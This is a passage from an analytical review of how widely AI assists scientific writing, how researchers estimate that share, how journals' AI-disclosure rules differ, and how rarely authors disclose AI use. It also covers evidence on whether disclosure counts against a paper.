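Estimates vary partly because of how they define AI assistance. A full text counts as assisted if AI edited any part of it, so it is more likely to count than its abstract alone. Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random 255-word passages from each section, so that section length would not affect the results. In December 2025, they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. This may be because authors find it easier to let an LLM rephrase an argument than a list of doses and temperatures.

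Saad and Ting found that the full-text method can count growth in paper length as AI use. They tried the estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues on ten ordinary astronomy words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect LLMs to overuse. The estimate should have been zero, but it was 51%, higher than the 47% they got from the AI-favoured words. This happened because the median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Saad and Ting's own model also failed this test, giving 57%, until they calibrated it on the papers with disclosed AI use.

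They didn't repeat the test on biomedical papers, where the distortion may be smaller. Still, the possible distortion makes the 89% less reliable than the figures for 255-word passages, which don't depend on how long papers have become. Those figures reached about two-thirds for abstracts and discussions. They don't count papers in which AI edited only some other passage, so the true share of papers is probably higher. It seems safe to conclude that AI now has some part in most biomedical papers, but the evidence that the share is as high as nine in ten is much weaker.

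The astronomy figures are uncertain for a different reason. Nobody can observe how often astronomers would have used "underscore" in 2025 if LLMs didn't exist. Saad and Ting assume that the slow rise before 2020 continued, which gives an estimate of 54% for 2025. If they assume instead that human usage stopped changing in 2020, the estimate is 80%. They prefer the lower figure because nothing in the earlier record suggests that the rise was about to stop. The estimate never fell below 36% in any variation they tried.

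It is also unclear how far the results apply outside these fields. Holzwarth and colleagues included only English-language papers with the standard sections of a scientific article, which leaves out most of the humanities. Other researchers told Wang that the high figures were plausible but might not represent the whole scientific literature.

### Polishing, imitation and fading words

An LLM may add the same words when it polishes a paragraph as when it drafts one. Gray told Wang that this makes it hard for journals to screen out poor AI-generated papers, since every paper that has been through an LLM ends up with similar features. Saad and Ting wrote their own paper and then had the model Claude Opus 5 edit the prose throughout. Their measure would probably count the paper as assisted, as it would a paper written entirely by an LLM.

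Two findings about polishing seem to conflict. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts in each field, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point, which suggests that light correction leaves little trace. But in Saad and Ting's sample, nearly all the authors who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, and their papers used AI-favoured words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. Perhaps "language editing" often goes well beyond proofreading, as when an LLM asked to polish a sentence about the drug trial changed returns to hospital to "readmissions". Some authors may also describe drafting as editing, and word counts can't show which explanation is right.

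In a spring 2024 *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for writing assistance such as copy-editing and translation. Holzwarth and colleagues see this as support for their estimates, but the comparison is loose because the surveys measure the share of researchers who use AI, while the estimates are of the share of papers. A paper with six authors counts if only one of them used an LLM, so the share of papers could well be higher. Some respondents may also prefer not to admit using AI.

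Another approach is to run a detector on each document and count the ones it flags. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) checked nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering and found AI-generated writing in 29% of those filed in 2026. They apparently used the detector Pangram, whose maker gave them credits and a discount. The 29% figure is far below those for papers, as one would expect if most AI use is polishing and the detector mainly picks up generated text. Doctoral students may also behave differently from people writing papers, and the result depends on the detector's accuracy.

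All the word-count methods can count human imitation of AI prose as AI use. Researchers now read a lot of AI-assisted text, and some may have started to write "crucial" and "notably" on their own. Kobak and colleagues cite signs of this effect in spoken English but expect it to be much smaller and slower than the effect of direct LLM use. They may be right, but even a small effect would change the 2025 estimates considerably. Of the words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, at least one appeared in 83% of biomedical papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the rate in papers written without AI had stayed at 83%, the share of AI-assisted papers would be 12/17, or 71%. If imitation had raised that rate to 90%, the share would be 5/10, or 50%.

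Other authors avoid words that might reveal their use of AI. "Delve" has become less common in astronomy papers since mid-2024, after it became known as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" was still becoming more common in 2026. New models also tend to use different words. A method that assumes AI-assisted papers always use the same words at the same rate would mistake these changes for a decline in AI use. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used the words on their list at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026.

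The researchers allow for changes in the signal by remeasuring its strength every quarter in papers that disclose AI use. This works only if authors who disclose AI use write like those who use it without saying so. If disclosed papers contained twice as many AI-favoured words as undisclosed AI-assisted papers, the estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 percentage points. If they contained half as many, it would fall by 4. In simulations with a signal as weak as the one in 2026, the model produced erratic estimates without disclosed papers to calibrate it. The figure of 87% for early 2026 therefore depends heavily on just 175 papers whose authors chose to mention an LLM.

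## What must authors disclose, and which journals refuse AI text?

Most large publishers now require authors to disclose AI use, as those 175 astronomy papers do, but they disagree about which uses to disclose, where and in how much detail. *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, a tracker by Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, covers 49 policies of publishers, societies and journals as of October 2026. Of these, 44 require authors to disclose AI use, three cover only AI used in the research itself, and one doesn't require disclosure. A few journals discourage or refuse AI-assisted text even when the author declares it.

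### From a ban to a declaration

The ban on AI-generated text that *Science* announced in January 2023 was unusual from the start. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* compared publishers' policies and found no other that forbade such text. Springer Nature and Elsevier let authors use ChatGPT if they disclosed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* quotes the *Science* rule that a violation would be scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works".

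On 16 November 2023, ten months after banning AI-written text, the *Science* journals began to accept it if authors mentioned it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) quotes Thorp and executive editor Valda Vinson as saying that they had started with a very restrictive rule while they waited to see what scientists would accept, and that ICMJE and other bodies had since changed their policies. Both reasons concern what the community permits, not Thorp's earlier argument that text from ChatGPT is plagiarized.

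The rules have loosened further since then. According to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, the journals now regulate each use separately. Authors must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, with the model's name and version, and describe AI data analysis in the methods section. They don't have to declare AI literature searches or edits for clarity. Having ChatGPT rephrase a paragraph was arguably misconduct in February 2023, but authors can now do it without declaring it in the paper. It is less clear whether they can also leave it out of the cover letter, because the journals' general policy still requests that authors note any AI help with writing or presentation there.

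### Which uses authors must declare

ICMJE has the broadest rule. Its recommendations have, since January 2026, included a section that asks authors to disclose AI use at any stage, including editing, and names no exceptions. Read literally, it covers a grammar check. Oxford University Press chose a narrower rule when it revised its guidelines on 10 September 2026, the day Springer Nature launched its framework (Research Information, *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors*, 2026). Oxford expects book and article authors to disclose any "significant" use. Its announcement doesn't define the word, and authors could reasonably measure significance by how many sentences the tool changed or by whether it affected the conclusions.

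Springer Nature and PLOS more or less swapped positions during 2026. Springer Nature dropped its exemption for AI copy editing. Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* reproduces the old definition, under which a tool could change wording and formatting but not do "generative editorial work". In May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* still required authors to report any AI contribution to an article's contents, with no exception for light edits, but the updated policy, according to Manusights' *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, exempts corrections of spelling and grammar and rephrasing for clarity or conciseness.

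Both publishers wanted to make AI use clearer. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* explains the update by saying that researchers need to know which uses to disclose, and that undisclosed use can raise "red flags" for editors and readers. Springer Nature says a declaration removes doubt about what the AI did. The two policies help different groups, because an exemption gives authors certainty about what they may leave out, while a broad duty to declare gives readers more information.

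Springer Nature's new rule is also unclear about whether authors must disclose AI polishing. The version that circulated in August, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), classes polishing as a green use for which disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". This seems to encourage disclosure without requiring it, and Manusights reads it that way. But the company's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says both that authors "should" declare AI copy editing and that they must declare any use, so a careful author will declare polishing too.

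Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), updated in June, exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure. Authors must disclose translation and "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". The policy also exempts assistive technology that disabled authors use only for accessibility, so they don't have to reveal a disability in print.

### Where the statement goes and what it contains

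In the tracker, 31 policies place the statement in the methods section, 20 in the acknowledgments and nine in a separate declaration; some list more than one place. Policies commonly place disclosure of writing help in the acknowledgments and of research use in the methods, as in the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of a journal at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, which adapts ICMJE's wording, Longwoods also asks for a description in the cover letter.

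Where a disclosure statement appears determines who reads it and when. A cover letter goes to the editor, and many readers skip the acknowledgments. The BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) requires a statement immediately after the abstract, so referees know about any AI use before they reach the first argument. Authors often send a rejected paper to another journal and may have to move and rewrite the statement each time.

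Journals require disclosures ranging from one sentence to an appendix. ICMJE asks for the tool and its purpose. The JAMA Network's medical journals also ask for the version, manufacturer and dates of use, according to Manusights. PLOS asks how the authors checked the output. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of which elements AI generated, and leaves editors and reviewers to judge whether the use was appropriate.

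The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) requires the most disclosure. If authors used AI for anything more complex than translation, they must list the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts, so that readers can "reconstruct the steps taken by the author". This is easy after a single request, but after a week of exchanges with a chatbot, the list could be longer than the paper. Readers can't reproduce the text from the prompts, since an LLM's answers vary, but they can see whether the author asked for better grammar or for an objection to Hume, which is probably what a philosophy editor most wants to know.

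Elsevier publishes only a short declaration but asks authors to keep the tool's logs, their prompts and evidence of how they revised the output, such as tracked changes. Editors can then ask for these records if a question comes up.

Publishers are vaguer about what happens to authors who leave out the disclosure statement. ICMJE's AI section sets no penalty and leaves the matter to journals. PLOS, however, treated noncompliance as misrepresentation under its earlier policy, and under its 2026 rules undisclosed AI use can lead to an investigation, rejection or retraction, and a report to the author's institution.

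An omission is also hard to recognize. A paper in an Elsevier journal may lack a declaration because its authors used no AI, used it only for spelling, or hid their use of it. According to Manusights, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* instead requires an AI paragraph in every manuscript, with a set sentence for authors who used none. Authors who want to hide their AI use there have to make a false statement, which an editor can act on more easily than a missing one.

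| Policy | What authors declare | Where | Detail | Stated consequence of omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Any use | Cover letter and manuscript | Tool and purpose | Left to journals |
| *Science* journals, as of October 2026 | Drafting, translation and research use, but not language refinement | Acknowledgments or methods, plus cover letter | Model and version | Editors may decline the manuscript if authors use AI inappropriately |
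| Springer Nature, September 2026 | Any use, including copy editing | Declaration at the end, with research use in methods | Version, dates, prompts and extent of use | No specific penalty |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Restructured or translated text and other content, but not basic corrections | Separate section before the references | Tool, purpose and human oversight | No specific penalty |
| Oxford University Press, September 2026 | "Significant" use | Cover letter, plus methods or acknowledgments | How AI contributed | None in the announcement |
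| PLOS, 2026 | Generated or revised content and research use, but not language improvement | Methods, acknowledgments or figure legend | Tool, use, parts affected and checks | Rejection, retraction or expression of concern |
| BJPS, October 2026 | Any use | After the abstract, with an appendix if needed | Tool, dates and exact prompts | Possible retraction |

### Journals that discourage or refuse AI text

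Most journals require only that authors declare an acceptable use of AI, but at BJPS the declaration can count against the paper. The journal strongly discourages using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarize other people's work. It also discourages using AI to improve a manuscript's readability or organization, because referees and editors "would rather see an author's own phrasing". The more an author has relied on AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to desk-reject the paper, though they give no threshold.

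The editors do let authors use AI to draw up a preliminary reading list, and they may accept its use to write code for a formal model or in a paper about AI itself. They call the policy precautionary. Philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI, and AI is changing quickly, so the editors think being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive. They expect to revise the rules as opinion settles. The policy applies to new submissions, though the editors can still act on older ones if the AI use amounts to misconduct.

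Disclosing heavy AI polishing to BJPS makes a desk rejection more likely, which gives authors a reason to lie. Those who keep quiet risk retraction only if somebody finds out, and the journal doesn't let its referees run manuscripts through a detector. PLOS, by contrast, promises that a disclosure will not hurt a paper's chances, according to Manusights. BJPS's editors could reply that they care how an author arrived at an argument, so they can't ask about it and then ignore the answer. This reply is convincing when a chatbot supplied the argument, but weaker when it only improved readability, because authors who write clumsy English are at a disadvantage whether or not they use AI.

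Several Chinese journals refused AI-assisted manuscripts outright in October 2026, and Zhong quotes their reasons. The editors of *Wutaishan Yanjiu* had received manuscripts with empty content, padded prose and disconnected arguments. Some also altered quotations or invented sources or historical facts. The editors will reject any manuscript that AI generated, rewrote, polished or translated, and may limit or refuse the author's later submissions. Shenyang Normal University's three journals complained that more and more authors were using AI without saying so. They now want the topic, argument and wording to be the author's own. *Qingnian Xuebao* invited "handmade" (手搓) manuscripts and made authors responsible for any AI use that its editors miss, including in articles it has already published.

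Most of these complaints don't justify a ban on polishing. A historian who uses a chatbot to smooth an accurate article hasn't invented any sources. Authors who ignored a request to disclose AI use can also ignore a ban, so the Shenyang rule mainly takes the tool away from honest people. Only *Qingnian Xuebao*'s argument that a view cannot be separated from its wording counts against polishing itself. The editors do have a practical point, because polishing and drafting can produce the same words, so an editor who allows polishing can't easily spot drafting. But that also makes a ban on polishing just as hard to enforce.

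These journals are not typical of Chinese publishing. Yue reported in August that *Xiaofei Jingji* lets authors use AI for polishing, proofreading, formatting and literature searches if they name the tool and describe what it did. It forbids them to let AI take the lead in writing or rewriting the core content. The Shenyang journals and *Qingnian Xuebao* say their refusals apply for the time being.

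### Should light editing be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption say that requiring disclosure is unfair to people who write in a second language. A native English speaker can write a fluent paragraph without help, while a Korean oncologist may need a chatbot or a paid editor. If readers think less of papers that mention AI, a disclosure rule mostly hurts researchers like the oncologist. Many researchers in Oxford University Press's survey feared this kind of reaction.

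According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025), publishers often tell authors how to declare professional language editing, so a similar statement about AI would treat the two kinds of help alike. Readers may still see them differently, since they are unlikely to suspect a paid copy editor of having written the paper.

Supporters also argue that light editing is too trivial to report. If AI is now used in some way in most biomedical papers, requiring disclosure of every use would put nearly the same sentence in most of them. Readers would learn to skip it, and might then miss a disclosure that a chatbot wrote a paper's discussion section.

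Critics answer that nobody can say where light editing stops, and journal policies are good evidence for this. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* exempts making a text more concise, as PLOS does. Elsevier requires a declaration if the tool substantially restructures the sentences, which is hard to avoid when cutting a paragraph by a third. The policies differ even more on translation. JCOM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* treats it, like spelling and grammar correction, as routine editing that needs no disclosure, while PLOS recommends disclosing it and Elsevier and *Science* require it.

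Authors may also not notice when an edit is no longer light. The researcher whose "returned to hospital" became "readmissions" would have claimed the exemption in good faith.

An exemption for spelling and basic grammar is fairly easy to defend against these objections, since an author can check at a glance that the tool changed "recieved" to "received" and nothing else. An exemption for clarity is harder to defend, because editing for clarity requires deciding what the sentence means. Elsevier's line between the two is imperfect, but authors can at least use tracked changes to see whether the tool restructured their sentences.

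A declaration wouldn't have revealed the "readmissions" error either. A reader who learns that AI edited the language still doesn't know which words it changed. Finding out requires comparing the text before and after editing, and usually only the author has both versions.

### One discussion section under three policies

Suppose a researcher writes the discussion section of a drug-trial paper in Spanish, then asks a chatbot to translate it into English and cut it by a third. The researcher wrote that the drug may have kept some patients out of hospital, although the patients on the placebo were older. In the chatbot's fluent, shorter version, the drug "kept patients out of hospital", and the caveat about age is missing.

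The researcher could probably submit this to PLOS without a disclosure statement. PLOS exempts rephrasing for conciseness, and it recommends but does not strictly require disclosing translation. Dropping the caveat arguably revised the content, and PLOS does want authors to disclose content revisions, but the researcher would first have to notice that the caveat was missing.

Elsevier requires a declaration for the translation, and also for the shortening if it substantially changed the structure. In a statement before the references, the researcher would name the chatbot, explain what it did and confirm that they reviewed the result. Elsevier also says that someone who understands both languages and the science well should check the translation. That check is more likely than the declaration to restore the caveat.

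A philosopher of medicine could prepare a paper for BJPS in the same way, although the journal doesn't publish drug trials. BJPS would require one line of disclosure after the abstract for the translation alone. Its sample statement is for a paper that ChatGPT-5 translated from German. Shortening the paper with AI counts as help with readability, so the philosopher would probably have to add the dates and exact prompts, and would run a higher risk of desk rejection. *Wutaishan Yanjiu* would refuse the paper for the translation alone.

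A manuscript that follows PLOS's rules can therefore break an Elsevier journal's rules if the author resubmits it there unchanged after a rejection.

### The university presses' charter

On 12 November 2026, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter on AI. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports that they committed to keeping human judgment central to the use of AI in publishing and to prioritizing rigorous peer review. Mandy Hill, managing director of Cambridge University Press, said that people trusted the content less because papers were appearing faster while some publishers neglected peer review.

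These commitments concern how presses behave, so authors such as the Spanish-speaking researcher would still need each publisher's instructions to know what to declare. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*, for example, asks authors to describe AI data analysis in the methods section and AI-generated visuals in the captions, with the tool's name and version.

In 2025 the STM Association published nine classes of AI use, which give publishers a common vocabulary. It left each publisher to decide which classes authors must declare, and whether they do so at submission, in the published paper or both. Oxford University Press says that work on a global reporting standard is continuing. Such a standard would help authors who move a paper between journals only if it settled the questions that the charter and the classification leave open, including whether a translated paragraph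 needs a declaration.

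## Do authors disclose AI use, and do the rules change behaviour?

Most authors who use AI to write don't disclose it. Researchers who searched published papers found disclosure statements in 0.1% to 2.5% of them, far below the estimated share that involve AI. When journals ask directly at submission, authors say they used AI for about 3% to 6% of manuscripts. It is harder to tell whether the rules have changed how much authors use AI, because the largest study of the question lacks the dates when journals adopted their policies.

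### Growth with and without a policy

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares the AI policies of 5,114 journals with 5.2 million papers that those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. All the journals were in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026.

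The two researchers gathered the policies by hand in January 2025. They had one LLM sort the policies into four classes and a second LLM check the sorting, and people settled any disagreements between the models. Of the journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI text, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. One of those two, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that its office couldn't screen for AI use consistently. Because the last two classes were so small, He and Bu merged the four into journals with a policy (70%) and journals without one.

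They estimated the amount of AI text in each group's abstracts with the mixture model, using only adjectives. From 2023 the estimates rose at a similar pace in both groups. Average growth was about 4% a month in journals with a policy and 6% in journals without one, but the monthly figures varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.722). Keyword counts and the excess-vocabulary method showed similar trends.

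Policies may still have had an effect despite this result. The test compared only a few dozen noisy monthly figures, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the averages differ in the direction one would expect if policies slowed AI use a little.

The missing adoption dates are a bigger problem. A journal that adopted its policy in December 2024 counts as having had one throughout, even though nearly all the papers in the study came before it. By October 2025, almost 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of them had been in the no-policy group at the start of the year. Publication also takes months, so a paper from early 2025 may follow rules from early 2024. And many authors finish a draft before choosing a journal, or send it to a second journal after a rejection, so they may have written the paper before the policy of the journal that publishes it applied to them.

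Even with perfect dates, growth in AI text would be a poor measure of whether a disclosure rule works. Nearly all journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so AI text could spread there as fast as anywhere else even if every author obeyed the rule. Only the 27 journals with bans were trying to stop it. The mixture model also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so it can't show whether authors respect a policy that permits only polishing. He and Bu acknowledge most of this. They conclude in their abstract that current policies have "largely failed", but say in their discussion that the results don't necessarily mean the policies are ineffective.

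### Seventy-six disclosures

He and Bu also counted disclosures. They obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, including 75,172 published since the start of 2023. Software searched for phrases such as a chatbot's name or a verb like "assisted" near "language model", and an LLM read the matching paragraphs to exclude papers that only studied AI. That left 76 papers whose authors disclosed AI help with writing, or 0.1% of the 75,172. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023, roughly one paper, to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

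For that last quarter, He and Bu report a ratio of 40 to 1 between AI use and disclosure. They divided an estimate of about 17% by the disclosure rate of 0.43%. The 17% is the share of text that came from AI, not the share of papers that used it. Ten abstracts that each have a tenth of their text from AI give the same estimate as one written entirely by AI and nine written without it. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many papers that used AI disclosed it, though Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* reads it as one in 40 suspected papers admitting AI use, and He and Bu describe it in much the same way.

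The true gap could therefore be much wider. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 53% of biomedical abstracts in 2025 showed signs of AI, which is more than 120 times the 0.43% disclosure rate. However, many of those authors had probably only polished their English, which Springer Nature and others exempted from disclosure at the time. Nobody knows how many of the authors who disclosed nothing broke a rule. The 0.43% is also uncertain, because it represents at most 19 disclosures among the 4,513 papers from 2025 in the sample.

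He and Bu may also have missed some statements. Their article gives the total for methods and acknowledgments sections only, although the supplement also lists search terms for separate AI declarations. A count limited to those two sections would miss the separate statements in Elsevier journals. No search of published papers can find disclosures in cover letters.

Other counts of published papers found slightly higher disclosure rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) covered 2,762 articles from January to July 2025. According to Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, only about 2.5% had a disclosure statement, and most of those statements just named the tool and said the authors took responsibility. That is still about six times the rate He and Bu found for early 2025. Disclosure habits in medical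 education may differ from those in other fields, but the automated search probably also missed some disclosures.

In He and Bu, two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is about the share of all journals that had one. If papers overall were spread across journals in the same proportion, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where a rule required it. That assumption is doubtful because the full texts came disproportionately from open-access journals. Also, 76 papers are too few to show a modest difference.

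### When the submission form asks

Since August 2023, the 13 medical journals of the JAMA Network have asked every author whether AI helped to create or edit the manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues reported that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025. The team's final results, published in *JAMA* in January 2026, covered more than 105,000 manuscripts and put the rate at 3.3%. A MedPage Today article, reposted in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), adds that the rate rose from 1.71% at the start of the study to 5.97% by October 2025. About two-thirds of the declared uses were to correct or refine language, and 5.5% were for drafting.

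In April 2024, BMJ Group introduced a compulsory question about AI use for authors submitting to its journals. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of the 25,114 research manuscripts that the group's 49 journals received over the next seven months. Of those who did, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, and almost a third didn't name the tool.

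| Study | Where authors could disclose | Period | Papers | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published papers, all fields | January 2023 to mid-2025 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | Published articles, 24 journals | January to July 2025 | 2,762 | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues, final results | Submission form, 13 journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | over 105,000 | 3.3% |
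| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submission form, 49 journals | April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. He and Bu looked only for help with writing, while the medical journals also recorded AI use in data analysis and literature searches. But there is good evidence that many authors who tell a journal they used AI never tell its readers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles published from January 2022 to March 2025 in *JAMA Network Open*, one of the 13 journals. Only 15 articles (0.2%) mentioned an LLM's help with the writing, although 4.1% of the journal's authors had declared AI use at submission.

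These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wolfrath and colleagues included articles from before ChatGPT. If the journal published at a steady rate and all 15 disclosures came after the question was added to the form, the published rate would be about 0.4%. Only a little over half of the uses declared across the JAMA Network were for editing or drafting, and counting only those would reduce the 4.1% to about 2.4%. The rate at submission would still be about six times the published rate. Some of the missing disclosures were in manuscripts that the journal rejected. For the rest, authors presumably declared AI use on the form but didn't add it to the acknowledgments.

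Asking authors directly seems to work better than a line in the journal's instructions, but most AI use still goes undeclared. BMJ authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of manuscripts in a year when at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts showed measurable signs of it. The BMJ team concluded in a preprint of its study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, that compulsory questions "may have only limited value".

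Authors who use AI may have become less likely to say so, even though declarations have become more common. The rate of declarations at the JAMA Network journals grew three and a half times in about two years. Over a similar period, the estimated share of biomedical abstracts with signs of AI grew almost sixfold, from 9% to 53%.

### Why authors say nothing

Many authors don't know what they are supposed to declare. In Oxford University Press's survey, 74% didn't know, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% kept any record of how they used AI. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) describes a different survey, from 2026, in which about a third of researchers had never disclosed AI use when publishing.

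Authors who are unsure what to disclose tend to make up their own rule. Avi Staiman, who owns a company that edits and translates papers and has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen about one who reports AI use only for tasks he couldn't have done himself. Others don't realize they are using AI, because Microsoft and other companies have built it into ordinary software. A researcher who helped design a disclosure form told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that declaring language help "would never cross my mind", because the AI wasn't creating anything. Later in the conversation, the researcher remembered using AI to come up with titles.

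Even conscientious authors can misremember what AI contributed to a paper. In an experiment by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, people wrote and developed ideas with or without AI. A week later, they often couldn't say whether a given sentence or idea had been theirs or the AI's, and they made the most mistakes when both had worked on it. Authors who declare AI use months after starting a paper are likely to do worse.

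Some authors deliberately do not disclose that they used AI. Staiman thinks the main reason is fear that one hostile editor or reviewer will hold AI use against the paper. He also says some authors know publishers rarely check. His company gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts that AI wrote or translated.

He and Bu describe the authors' failure to disclose AI use as cautious behaviour. Glynn, a critic interviewed about their study in The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, disagreed: "I would describe it as a lie." This seems too harsh for an author whose journal exempts light editing and who misjudges where light editing ends. It is fairer for the JAMA Network, whose disclosure question explicitly mentions editing. An author who had ChatGPT rewrite three paragraphs and answers no has made a false statement, though they may have thought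 of ChatGPT as a better spell-checker.

### Does disclosure hurt a paper?

Experiments suggest that authors' fears are partly justified. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organizations that disclosed AI use lost trust. The effect was smaller among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy. In another experiment it describes, readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when its creator was labelled as an AI user, but they considered the creator less qualified, which may matter more to a scientist looking for a job than a low opinion of one paper.

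Most of this work wasn't about research papers, and the results for scientific abstracts are less discouraging. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues showed readers abstracts labelled with different amounts of human and AI involvement. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by an LLM highest for clarity, and those written by an LLM alone lowest for quality and trust. Without a label, readers speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure ended the speculation and made readers trust the abstract more.

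If this holds for journal reviewers, the authors with the least to hide are keeping quiet about their AI use for no good reason. A line saying that a chatbot edited the English might even help a paper whose fluent style would otherwise arouse suspicion. But a reviewer with a pile of manuscripts may be looking for a reason to reject one, unlike a reader who rates an abstract with nothing at stake.

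AI systems now help with reviewing as well, and disclosures of AI use may affect their ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, an experiment from November 2026, had six AI reviewers rate versions of papers that carried different statements about AI use. The statements ranged from help with writing, to an AI agent that carried out research, to an AI author that did all the work. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings to papers described as entirely the work of AI, and for three of them the statement about a research agent also lowered ratings significantly.

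The researchers then simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer decides and only one paper discloses the use of an agent. A second review would change some decisions anyway, so they compared the disclosing paper with a paper reviewed again without a disclosure. Across the three AI reviewers, disclosure raised the share of originally accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real conferences use several reviewers, and the penalty would matter most to an author who discloses when others don't, because if most papers disclosed the same thing, their ratings would all fall together.

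Real submissions provide only weak evidence that editors penalise declared AI use. Perlis and colleagues found that declared AI use was more common in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may be penalising the declaration, but it could equally be that AI is used more often in weaker manuscripts or in types of article that journals reject more often. Separating these explanations would require editors to judge the same manuscript with and without the declaration.

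### Better forms and records

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tried to make disclosure easier with DAISY, an online form that takes an estimated five to ten minutes. Authors rate how much AI helped with each of six activities, including brainstorming, coding, drafting and language editing. They can add details, such as which tools they used and how they checked the output. DAISY then turns the answers into a statement they can edit.

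In a test, 31 researchers each chose a paper they had helped to write. They wrote a disclosure statement for it unaided, then used the form to generate another. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each statement for six elements: the tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, the purpose, the extent of use, and whether the authors took responsibility for the content. The unaided statements contained an average of 1.90 elements and the generated ones 4.42. Only 16% of unaided statements included where in the paper AI was used, compared with 81% of generated ones.

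An ordinary disclosure can leave out a lot. In one example, an author writing without DAISY said that ChatGPT had helped with "grammar edits". After using DAISY, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. Such omissions may help to explain why astronomy papers that disclose only language editing contain so many AI-favoured words.

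The average scores probably exaggerate the benefit. DAISY covers nearly everything on the checklist, so a completed form is bound to score well. Participants also all used it second, after already thinking about the paper once. They felt no less comfortable with the more detailed statements, but they didn't have to submit them to a journal. The form can help authors who forget to mention AI use, but it can't stop someone from hiding it by choosing "none" six times.

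A disclosure form completed at submission still relies on researchers remembering how they used AI. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December), Trattner (2026) proposes that, as they work, researchers keep a short record of the choices AI influences, so that other people could check them. Trattner argues that researchers currently disclose that they used AI but not which choices it influenced, and that they now use it to help decide what to study.

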